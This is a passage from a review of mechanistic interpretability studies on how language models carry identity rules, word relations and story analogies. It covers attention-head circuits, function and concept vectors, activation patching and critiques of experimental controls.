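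The other known component is the set of heads that produce function vectors. Eric Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors in 2024, find these heads by first shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output at the last token with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back. The average over many prompts is the head's average indirect effect. The function vector adds up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

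*v* = Σₕ *ā*ₕ

Here *ā*ₕ is the average vector that head *h* adds to the residual stream at the last token. Adding *v* to the residual stream in a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vector that makes a model produce the antonym of each input word. A vector taken from one prompt format may not match the vector for the same relation in another format, a problem *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examines.

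For ABA and ABB, a head's average indirect effect correlates strongly with its score as a symbolic induction head (*r* = 0.86, or 0.82 in the earlier version). Yang and colleagues conclude that these are essentially the same heads. Some of this correlation is due to the method, since both scores come from patching a head's output at the last token of the same kind of prompt. The indirect effect at the third word of each example is more informative. It correlates with the symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but not with the symbolic induction scores (0.06). The model apparently computes the rule separately in each example, and the symbolic induction heads then combine the results.

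### Twelve more models and two more tasks

The published version extends the patching to 13 models from four families. With ten examples, every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model got nearly all the patterns right, and each had significant heads of all three types in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few or no symbol abstraction heads but had significant heads of the other two types. So finding the later stages in a model doesn't show that it has the whole circuit.

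Li and Webb trained models with the same design as GPT-2 Small from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts. These models did develop symbol abstraction heads, so GPT-2's failure doesn't come from its design.

The first extra task uses letter strings. Llama-3.1-70B got 99.2% right when the last letter moved one step forward in the alphabet, as in [i j k] to [i j l], and 82.0% when the first letter moved one step back, as in [j k l] to [i k l]. The second task uses pairs of synonyms, such as "lazy: idle", or antonyms, such as "energetic: idle". The model only had to rank the right word above one wrong word, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 77.0% on synonyms and 88.4% on antonyms.

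Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in both tasks, but retrieval alone can't solve either one because the answer may not be in the prompt. In the letter-string task, the MLP layers had their main effect after most of the retrieval heads. This suggests that the model first retrieves the corresponding letter and then moves it along the alphabet.

The stages recur more reliably than the individual heads do. This table gives the correlation between heads' scores for the two rules within each task:

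| Heads | ABA and ABB | Forward and back | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The correlation of −0.63 means the heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least, or have the opposite effect, for antonyms. Between identity rules and letter strings, the correlations ranged from 0.20 for symbol abstraction heads to 0.43 for retrieval heads. Retrieval heads for word pairs had almost nothing in common with those for the other two tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a common sequence of stages, but much less for a single circuit for all analogies.

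### What more examples change

Llama-3.1-70B is already good at the task after two examples, so it reveals little about how the circuit responds as examples accumulate. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied three smaller models. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, got only 17% of ABA patterns right after one example but 99% after ten. (It got 57% of ABB patterns right after one example, so it seems to have a bias towards repeating the last word.)

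Wessel found all three types of head in each model after a single example. In Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly the same heads ranked highest as the number of examples rose from one to ten, and their effects grew. The largest increase was in Gemma's top symbolic induction head, whose causal mediation score on ABB rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

In Qwen 3 4B, however, the top symbolic induction head's score rose from 2.2 after one example to 3.5 after two, then fell to 1.7 after ten. Wessel suggests that the effect spreads over more heads. The scores after one example come only from prompt pairs that the model answered correctly, which for Gemma on ABA were a small minority. They therefore show that the circuit is present when the model succeeds, but don't establish whether it also works on prompts where the model fails.

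Patching between prompts of different lengths addresses this problem, because it includes the failures. Wessel ran the models on prompts with ten examples, saved the outputs of the relevant heads and copied them into prompts with one example. The short prompt contained the last example and the unfinished example from the long one. These are the results for ABA:

| Heads patched | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
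|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 60% | 27% |
| Symbol abstraction | 20% | 82% | 57% |
| Symbolic induction | 71% | 83% | 83% |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with other words | 54% | 83% | 56% |
| Retrieval | 67% | 85% | 86% |
| All three types | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Random other heads | 9% | 67% | 30% |

The retrieval result is hard to interpret. Both prompts end with the same two words, so the copied output may simply contain the answer. Wessel argues that if patching only injected the answer, accuracy would reach the 99% that Gemma gets with ten examples. But the patch covers only a few of the 208 heads, so there's no particular reason to expect 99% even if it does only inject the answer.

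Patching symbolic induction heads from a prompt with different words gives better evidence, because the heads' output can't contain the answer. In Llama, this worked as well as patching from a prompt with the same words. In Gemma it gave about two-thirds as much improvement, and in Qwen about half. The signal in Llama seems to depend almost entirely on the rule, while in Gemma and Qwen it also depends on the words.

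Wessel also patched prompts that had no examples, only two words and their carets. Without patching, Gemma continued with the first word 1% of the time and with the second 8% of the time. After Wessel copied in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA prompt, Gemma gave the first word 56% of the time. When the outputs copied into the same prompts came from an ABB prompt, it gave the second word 73% of the time.

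A function vector worked even better. Wessel built one vector per rule from the average outputs of 29 heads and added it to the residual stream at layer 12 of prompts without examples. On ABA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. Then Wessel ablated one group of heads at a time while adding the vector:

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
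| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads off | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads off | 13% | 29% |

The vector can largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but it depends on the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. This result directly tests and supports the division of labour that Yang and colleagues proposed. However, the vector had to be 25 times its natural size. At its natural size, accuracy on ABA was only 2%. A strong signal of this kind is therefore sufficient, but with ordinary prompts, the model must convey the rule more efficiently, or through other components as well.

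Wessel repeated the search for heads on letter strings in Gemma. The top symbolic induction head and the top retrieval head were the same as for identity rules, and their scores grew about 5-fold and 1.6-fold, respectively, between one example and ten. The symbol abstraction heads were different, which makes sense if this stage compares items, since checking whether two words are the same differs from checking whether one letter follows another. The evidence from prompts with few examples is thin because Gemma got so few of the backward steps right that no usable pairs remained for retrieval heads after one example, and only four after two. Wessel didn't try patching between prompts of different lengths on this task.

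### Is the variable a symbol?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because it has two properties of symbol processing. The first is invariance, meaning that the representation of A is the same whichever word fills the role. The second is indirection, meaning that the model first computes a pointer and then uses it to fetch content stored elsewhere. The researchers think this partly supports each side of the old debate. The network developed these mechanisms without having them built in, which counts against the view that symbols must be innate. But it apparently needed something like symbols to solve the task, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

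A more modest reading is that A means "the first word of the example" and B means "the second". In RASP, the programming language described earlier, the whole procedure takes four lines. Leave out the carets and line breaks, and let `example` be the number of the example a word belongs to and `place` its place there (0, 1 or 2):

```
same   = select(example, example, ==) and select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
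role   = aggregate(same, place)
next   = aggregate(select(place, 2, ==), role)
answer = aggregate(select(example, example, ==) and select(place, next, ==), tokens)
```

The first line finds earlier copies of a word in the same example. At the second "cup", `role` is 0, because the first "cup" is at place 0. The third line collects this number from the third word of each complete example, and the last line returns the word at that place in the unfinished example, which is "fork". Under ABB, the number is 1 and the answer is "moon". No variable in the program has to represent anything more than a place.

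Several of the experiments fit this reading. Yang and colleagues propose that the values of symbol abstraction heads contain a word's place. In the similarity analysis, they compared these values at the first two words of an example, where role and place can't be told apart because the first word is A and the second is B under both rules. The same is true of the keys of retrieval heads. With the four-word rules, symbolic induction heads matched on place more than on the previous role.

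Wessel's prompts without examples contain two different words and no repetition, so only the order of the words defines their roles. Retrieval heads could still use the injected signal to pick the right word. Wessel describes the task as essentially a three-column table with a copying operation.

The patching rules out the simplest version of this reading, in which the signal encodes a fixed position in the whole prompt. The signal works in both one-example and ten-example prompts, even though the ten-example prompt ends 54 tokens later. It could still encode a fixed distance back from the final caret. In every identity-rule prompt, the A word is three tokens before that caret and the B word is one token before it, so copying the word three tokens back would always give the right answer for ABA.

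Researchers would have to vary the layout to separate roles from places. They could, for example, insert an irrelevant word at different points in the examples, or reorder the items in the unfinished example and label each one. A model that relied on places or distances would then copy the wrong word. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wessel did this with the identity rules.

The other tasks help only a little. Letter strings also have a fixed layout, and the two rules always change either the first letter or the last. Word pairs are a better test, because a pointer to a position can't be used to distinguish a synonym from an antonym, but the evidence for the circuit is weakest there. The highest scores for symbol abstraction heads were roughly 0.06 for antonyms and 0.14 for synonyms, compared with about 0.5 for identity rules, and different heads handled synonyms and antonyms.

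A pointer to a place can still be a symbol. In an ordinary computer program, a variable is also a name for a location in memory, and its contents can change freely. The rule "repeat the first word" works for any word, as Marcus required of a relation between variables. On the modest reading, however, the model's A might not mean the same thing in a different arrangement. By the criteria set out at the start, the mechanism is nearly independent of particular tokens, but its independence of format is untested.

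### The same signature without attention

Li and Webb's small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. Instead, the models kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream at the final position. Later layers then rotated these parts, depending on the rule, so that the right word ended up in the part that determines the output. A model can therefore have the first stage of the circuit but finish the task quite differently, which is another reason for caution.

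To measure how far a model relies on an abstract role, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. In new prompts, they subtracted one average and added the other, then measured the "flip rate", the share of answers that switched to the one the opposite rule would give. With a large vocabulary, the flip rate was close to 100%. With only 100 words it was 5%, although the models had reached 95% accuracy on new prompts. Training with ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95% at the same vocabulary size. When each training word appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, the flip rate was near zero. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model relies on an abstract role, and varied training data increase that reliance.

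But a plain MLP with no attention also had a flip rate of 100%, in all five runs. This network takes the embeddings of all the words joined into one long vector, with separate weights for each position. It can't look anything up by matching queries with keys, and nothing in its design would let it apply a rule learned at one position to another. (The test was also less specific here. In a transformer the researchers changed the vector at one word, while in the MLP they had to change the whole hidden state.)

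Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms depend on varied data rather than on the transformer's design. Their result also limits what the flip rate can show, because with two rules, a network can reach 100% if it has one signal for "ABA or ABB" that doesn't depend on the words and controls the answer. A 100% flip rate is therefore evidence of invariance, but indirection requires separate evidence, such as Wessel's finding that the injected rule is of little use without the retrieval heads.

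Researchers also use the word "symbolic" in incompatible ways. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) applies it to heads that attend to particular tokens wherever they occur, as opposed to heads that attend to particular locations. The symbolic induction heads look more like positional heads by that definition. Another version of Wessel's paper, titled *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, calls the same circuit compositional.

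Griffiths and colleagues, who include Webb, distinguish between saying that a symbolic system describes the problem a network has learned to solve and saying that it describes the steps the network takes to solve it. They think that networks often only approximate symbolic systems, and that researchers still need a theory of when one system counts as implementing another. Researchers would need such a theory to judge whether Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma and Qwen implement a symbolic system, given that they still depend partly on the words used. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model implements symbolic processes or approximates them, and note that people's reasoning also depends on content.

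### Symbol processing by construction

The transformers that Smolensky and colleagues program by hand show what a fuller kind of symbol processing involves. One of their examples turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". The prompt then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", and the right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Both follow the template

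*x* was *V* by *y* → *V* (*y*, *x*)

The phrases that fill a role vary in length, so the verb and the second phrase don't always start at the same position. The fourth word is "translated" in the sentence that begins with "the program" but "was" in the one that begins with "my big dog". The system therefore has to use the constant words "was" and "by" to find where each phrase begins and ends, and then copy whole phrases into a new order.

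Smolensky and colleagues complete these patterns with productions, which are rules made of a condition and an action. The condition checks whether certain variables have certain values, and the action writes new values into variables. One set of productions breaks the prompt into its parts, and another generates the continuation. Their compiler turns the productions into a lower-level program built on queries, keys and values, and then into a slightly modified transformer that uses only attention and makes discrete choices.

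They use meaningless templates for the same reason that Yang and colleagues use random words. If a prompt shows that "twice x" gives "x x", a model may complete "twice a" because it knows English. It should also be able to learn from a prompt that "thrice x" gives "x x", and answer "a a" for "thrice a".

The hand-built system and the trained models both find content by matching its role and then copy it. Smolensky and colleagues say that finding their mechanisms in trained language models would vindicate symbolic theory. The retrieval heads are a promising partial match. Language models can also complete prompts like the one about the dog and the cat, but the ABA and ABB experiments never required a model to find where a phrase begins or ends, because every item was a single token between fixed separators.

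## How do language models carry a relation from one pair of words to another?

With ABA and ABB, a model can finish by copying a word from the prompt. It can't do that with word pairs, because the answer usually isn't there. Given "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a model that reasons by analogy has to work out that the first pair is a book and its author, then retrieve the author of the second book. Lee and colleagues looked for these steps in three open models: Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. (From here on, A, B, C and D are the four items in "A is to B as C is to D", not the roles of an identity rule.)

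Lee and colleagues built 50,000 analogies from a database of facts. They left out relations with several right answers, such as "interested in", and relations that change over time, such as "head of state". Then they applied the two filters described earlier, one for missing knowledge and one for shortcuts (answers that a model can give without B). Only 1,733 analogies passed for Llama, 1,753 for Gemma and 2,600 for Qwen. The models solved 47%, 43% and 57% of these, respectively. These scores understate what the models can do, because the shortcut filter removes only analogies whose answers a model can find. For the experiments, they drew 500 solved and 500 failed analogies per model.

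### Which words matter, and in which layers

They first used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to A, B, "as" or C, in one fifth of the layers at a time. Blocking B or C in the middle and upper layers clearly reduced accuracy, with B mattering in slightly earlier layers than C. Blocking A made little difference.

The order of the words probably explains this. A position can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Persuasion" is the same whatever comes next and can't contain the relation between the book and Jane Austen. The vector at "Jane Austen" can combine information about both, and the vector at "1984" can draw on all three items. The answer still depends on A, but B can already contain the relevant information about A by the time the final position collects its information, and knockout misses this kind of indirect route.

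In failed analogies, blocking "as" in the early and middle layers often changed the output. This shows only that "as" influences what the model produces, though Lee and colleagues took it as a hint that the word sometimes fails to pass the relation on. For failed analogies, they counted any change, even from one wrong answer to another.

They decoded the vectors at these positions with Patchscopes, which uses a model to turn its own vectors into text. For the vector at B, the decoding prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "The Sign of Four is to x", with the vector for Arthur Conan Doyle in place of x. They counted the relation as present if the model continued with "author of". They used another prompt, with no partner word, to check whether the vector still contained facts about Conan Doyle himself.

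The models' vectors contained facts about the individual items up to the middle and upper layers, in both solved and failed analogies. The relation appeared much less often in the failed ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that models fail when their vectors lack the relation rather than knowledge of the items.

The decoding prompt weakens this conclusion because it already contains "The Sign of Four", so the model could work out "author of" from a vector that encoded only "Arthur Conan Doyle". The prompt for C even contains D, the answer to the analogy. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions like these contain nothing that the original input text doesn't already provide. The gap between solved and failed analogies is harder to explain this way, but the failed ones may just involve pairs whose relation is harder to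 name. A useful control would be to decode Conan Doyle's vector from a sentence with no analogy in it. If that produced "author of" just as often, the experiment wouldn't show that B's vector contains the relation.

Further evidence suggests that models store what they need to compute a relation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested parallelogram arithmetic on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b, with sums such as Athens − Greece + China. With the raw vectors, the word nearest the result was correct (here, Beijing) 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first transformed the vectors with the weights of attention heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its spelling. So the raw vectors do contain regular relations, mixed with other information about the word. But the researchers did the subtraction themselves, and the model may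 never do anything like it.

### Two attempts to repair failed analogies

People usually find it hard to identify the relation in an analogy but fairly easy to apply it once they have it. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether the same is true of language models.

In the first experiment, the researchers took failed analogies based on three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of") and replaced A and B with a pair from an analogy that the model had solved. In a second experiment, they took the analogies that still failed and copied B's vector into the position of "as". They tried every combination of a source layer at B and a target layer at "as", and reported the best one.

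| Model | Errors fixed in total | Fixed by a new first pair | Remaining errors fixed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |

The patching figures are percentages of the errors that remained after the first experiment. In Gemma, for example, 61.6% of the errors remained, and patching fixed 38.1% of those, or about 23% of all the errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation, as well as identifying it, is a major difficulty for models.

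The first experiment doesn't quite show that the original pairs caused the failures. The models already solve about half of the filtered analogies, so almost any new first pair might turn some failures into successes. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with pairs from other failed analogies, which would show whether pairs from solved analogies help more.

The patching figures overestimate how well the patch would work on new analogies, because Lee and colleagues used the same cases to choose the best layers and to measure the success rate. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 layer combinations. Suppose each combination had a true success rate of 30% and was tested on 200 errors. If their results were independent, the best combination would still appear to fix about 41%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller. Choosing the layers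 on half of the errors and testing them on the other half would remove it.

In an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models tended to identify John Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. When a model got such a question wrong, copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct up to 66% of the errors. This count is even more generous than Lee and colleagues' because it treats an error as corrected if any combination of layers worked for that question, whereas Lee and colleagues used one combination for all the questions put to a model.

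Even with an unbiased figure, we wouldn't know why the patch works. It worked best when Lee and colleagues copied B's vectors from layers up to the middle of the model into early layers at "as". They think this supplies a relation that "as" had failed to pass on. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that similar patches in *Hopping Too Late* work because putting deeper vectors into shallow layers makes the model more likely to recall the relevant facts, which could also be happening here. Copying in B's vector from an analogy with a different relation would help to decide between these explanations, since the patch should then have little effect if the relation is what matters. Lee and colleagues don't report such a control.

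### Analogies between stories

Lee and colleagues also tested analogies between short stories. The model had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a source story, and the wrong option shared more nouns with the source than the right one did. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as solved only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would solve 25%. The three models they used, all tuned to follow instructions, solved 42%, 61% and 55% of the 360 questions.

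To measure how well a model lines up two stories, they introduced the mutual alignment score. Two tokens count as a match if each is the other's most similar token in the opposite story, judging by their vectors at a given layer. For *m* tokens in one story and *n* in the other,

score = number of mutual matches / min(*m*, *n*)

In one example, "water" matches "air" and "house" matches "lungs". When a model answered correctly, the source story had a higher alignment score with the analogous story than with the misleading one, especially in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the misleading story scored higher in most layers. This fits Gentner's theory that people pair up the objects of two situations by their roles. However, the result is only a correlation, as the researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the answer would change.

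They also trained linear probes to tell analogous pairs of stories from misleading ones, which averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the misleading pairs were chosen to share nouns. A probe could separate the two kinds by detecting shared nouns, without any information about the analogy.

Stronger models are much better at this kind of task. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models rank stories by how well they paralleled a given story. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters ranked a parallel story above a non-parallel one about half the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, commercial models from late 2025, did so 89% of the time. Only the companies that make these commercial models can patch them, so the mechanism Lee and colleagues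 describe comes from models that do the task poorly.

There is a similar gap between older and newer models for relations between words. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) looked for internal features that represent relations such as "is a kind of". Switching these features on or off had strong effects in Llama 3.1 but weak or unstable effects in the older GPT-2 and Pythia.

### Causing an answer and representing a relation

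If a model's vectors contain a relation such as "author of" or "opposite of", the components that hold it might cause the model's answer, and they might also represent the relation in the same way whatever the prompt looks like. A component can have one of these properties without the other. One attention head might be essential for producing opposites in English lists of word pairs but do something quite different in a multiple-choice test. Another might produce nearly the same vector for opposites in every format, while the rest of the model hardly uses that vector.

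Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson compared the two properties directly in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They had already proposed the idea in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025). They used seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories ("apple" and "fruit"), causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

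They ranked every attention head in two ways. The first is the average indirect effect, the score used to build function vectors. Its top heads are the ones that do most to restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt no longer show the relation. (For identity rules, these are largely the symbolic induction heads.) The second ranking uses representational similarity analysis. For each head, they calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, then checked how well these cosines matched a simple table:

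*T*ᵢⱼ = 1 if prompts *i* and *j* use the same relation, and 0 otherwise

A head gets a high score if it produces similar vectors for opposites in English, in French and in multiple-choice form, but different vectors for plurals, and a low score if it groups prompts by format instead. The sum of the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking is called a function vector, and the same sum for the second ranking is called a concept vector.

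Different heads came out on top. This table gives the number that appear in both rankings:

| Model | Top 5 of each | Top 20 of each | Top 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two kinds of head lie in similar layers, so depth doesn't explain the difference. The longer lists, of 100 heads each, overlap roughly three times as much as expected by chance in both models. Two random sets of that size would share about ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and about two in the 70B model, which has 5,120. So the heads with the strongest effects aren't the ones with the most abstract representations, but a head can rank fairly high on both.

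Function vectors depend heavily on format. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors for seven different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. For a single relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions had a cosine close to zero. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions required the model to reply with the word instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the grouping. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but their average cosine within a question type was 0.55, so they retain some information about format too.

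### What each vector does to "salty"

The researchers then added the vectors to the residual stream to see how the output changed. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation (opposites, for instance) with two of English-to-French translation, and ended with a new word. Models usually continue with a translation. For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and only 2% to "sweet".

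They extracted a vector for "opposite of" from each format and added it to this prompt. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | sweet +56, fresh +16 | sweet +49, fresh +8 |
| Open-ended, French | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54, fresh +9 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

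Both vectors make the model answer "sweet" when they are extracted from open-ended English prompts. The function vector extracted from French prompts promotes "su" and "dou", the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet, so it carries over the language of the prompts along with the relation. The function vector extracted from multiple-choice prompts mostly promotes an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts look like "(d)", and the relation has no visible effect on the output. The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases.

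"Salty" is an especially clear case, and the researchers had tuned the vectors' strength on prompts about opposites, choosing ten times the natural size for this model. But they found the same general pattern with 100 prompts per relation. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on which prompts they came from.

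The researchers tested whether the concept vector represents "opposite of" or only "opposite of, in English". They used Spanish prompts that mixed opposites with translations into English. After "vivo" (alive), a concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to answer "muerto" (dead). The vector strengthened the relation without switching the answer to English.

A model can therefore represent a relation in a form that hardly depends on the format and still produce its answers mainly through components that do depend on it. Finding only the concept vector could wrongly suggest that these models solve analogies with an abstract relation, while finding only the function vector could wrongly suggest that they have no such relation.

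### How closely are function vectors tied to format?

Two vectors can be perpendicular and still have the same effect, because later layers can respond in the same way to different inputs. Opiełka and colleagues found some evidence of this when they copied the output of single heads from one prompt format into another. Copying the most effective head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. So the output of these heads contains some information about the relation that works in both formats, although the full function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output a bracket. Copying in the opposite direction raised the probability by only 0.02.

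Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, six models and eight phrasings per task, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". Nadaf's vectors are differences between whole residual streams, not sums of selected heads. Most worked nearly as well on other phrasings as on their own. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on opposites was 74% either way, and accuracy on capital cities fell only from 67% to 63%. For a given task, the cosine between two vectors barely predicts whether one will work in place of the other, which weakens any argument based only on vectors being nearly perpendicular. But in all eight phrasings the model has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from options, so the experiment doesn't contradict the result with the bracket.

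Other comparisons of formats have given mixed results. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago") and from instructions ("Map a country to its capital city"). The top 20 heads for each method had only seven in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This supports the view that a model uses different components when the same task is presented differently.

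Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found more sharing in models that accept both text and images. They took the vector at the end of a list of text examples, such as countries and their capitals, and copied it into a prompt that contained only a picture, such as a country's flag. One model, Idefics2, then answered correctly 51% of the time on average over six tasks, compared with 18% when the text examples were simply included in its prompt. The vector came entirely from text but works on pictures, so it must be fairly abstract, and it clearly causes the answer. But Luo and colleagues copied the output of a whole layer, which would include the contributions of both kinds of head. The abstract part of the vector could therefore come from heads like those behind concept vectors, while other heads provide most of the causal effect.

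The heads with the highest average indirect effect can drive the answer, but other sets of heads may do so too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads in Gemma-2-2B by a different criterion and got a group from earlier layers. Vectors built from these heads steered the model about as well as those from the usual selection.

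A vector can change a model's outputs without carrying the relation its makers intended. A forum post, *The imposters among us*, describes vectors for tasks such as "three months later" in Llama-3.2-3B. When the examples used only four different months, the model did the task fairly well, and adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8% to 26%. But with examples drawn from September to December, 95% of the answers were the month before or after the one in the question, whatever the size of the shift. Accuracy rose because an adjacent month is sometimes the right answer. The result covers only one model and one family of tasks, but it shows why it helps to look at the actual outputs, as in the "salty" example, and not only at average accuracy.

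### Do concept vectors matter to the model's own answers?

Concept vectors do steer the model, which is an objection to the claim that abstract representations don't drive the answer. In the "salty" example, adding the concept vector from multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 35 points, while the function vector from the same prompts had no noticeable effect. Later layers must be able to use the concept vector, since adding it changes the model's output.

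Language models can apparently use concept vectors only under certain conditions. When the prompt contained no examples, function vectors could make the model perform the task, but concept vectors had almost no effect. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a concept vector can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but can't introduce one. If so, their patching experiments would have missed this effect, because the average indirect effect measures whether a head can restore a relation that the examples no longer show. A head that only strengthens an existing relation would score close to zero, even if it made a real difference on ordinary prompts.

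There are two proposed explanations of how concept-vector heads and function-vector heads fit together. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which turn it into an answer in the right format. Or concept-vector heads might be a separate backup that does little unless the main route fails.

Removing the heads gives some evidence on this. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on continuing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They removed heads in order of function-vector score or concept score, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing equally many random heads. Removal by function-vector score lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, with 12.5% of the heads removed. Removal by concept score lowered it by up to 20.7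 points more, with 19.5% removed.

Concept-vector heads therefore seem to contribute to the model's answers, though less than function-vector heads. This counts somewhat against the backup explanation, because removing a backup should do little harm while the main mechanism still works. But the test removed almost a fifth of a model's heads, far more than the handful that make up a concept vector. The two rankings overlap more as the lists get longer, so some of the damage may come from removing function-vector heads that also rank fairly high for concepts.

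## Why do models that can represent a relation still give the wrong kind of answer?

A model can represent a relation well and still answer on some other basis, such as a familiar sequence or a shared object. Researchers first debated this using letter-string puzzles, with only the models' answers as evidence, and later studies examined the models' internal workings.

### The letter-string dispute

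Webb and colleagues gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter one step forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter one step back, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that is out of place, and sorting. Harder puzzles also rearranged the second string. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. (If students got 50% of a set right, GPT-3 would get about 64%.) GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle (correlation 0.7). From these results and the "cold cool warm" puzzles, Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of "successor" that it could apply in different domains.

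Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and changed the step from one letter to two. The new alphabet began with x y l k w b, and t n j r q a h came two letters later. If x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a, because a is two places after r. The 121 students they tested did about as well on these puzzles as on ordinary ones. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and sorting, the only two that never require a letter from outside the string. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet but kept the step at one, GPT-3 retained at least 30% of its original accuracy on everything except moving the first letter back.

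Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped, most of all with symbols. The gap was smaller on puzzles that also rearranged the second string in one way, because people found these hard too. They got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%.

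Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness with grids of numbers, where the solver works out a missing entry. The blank is normally in the bottom right corner. When they put it in a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could correctly locate the blank in all nine positions, so it hadn't simply failed to find it.

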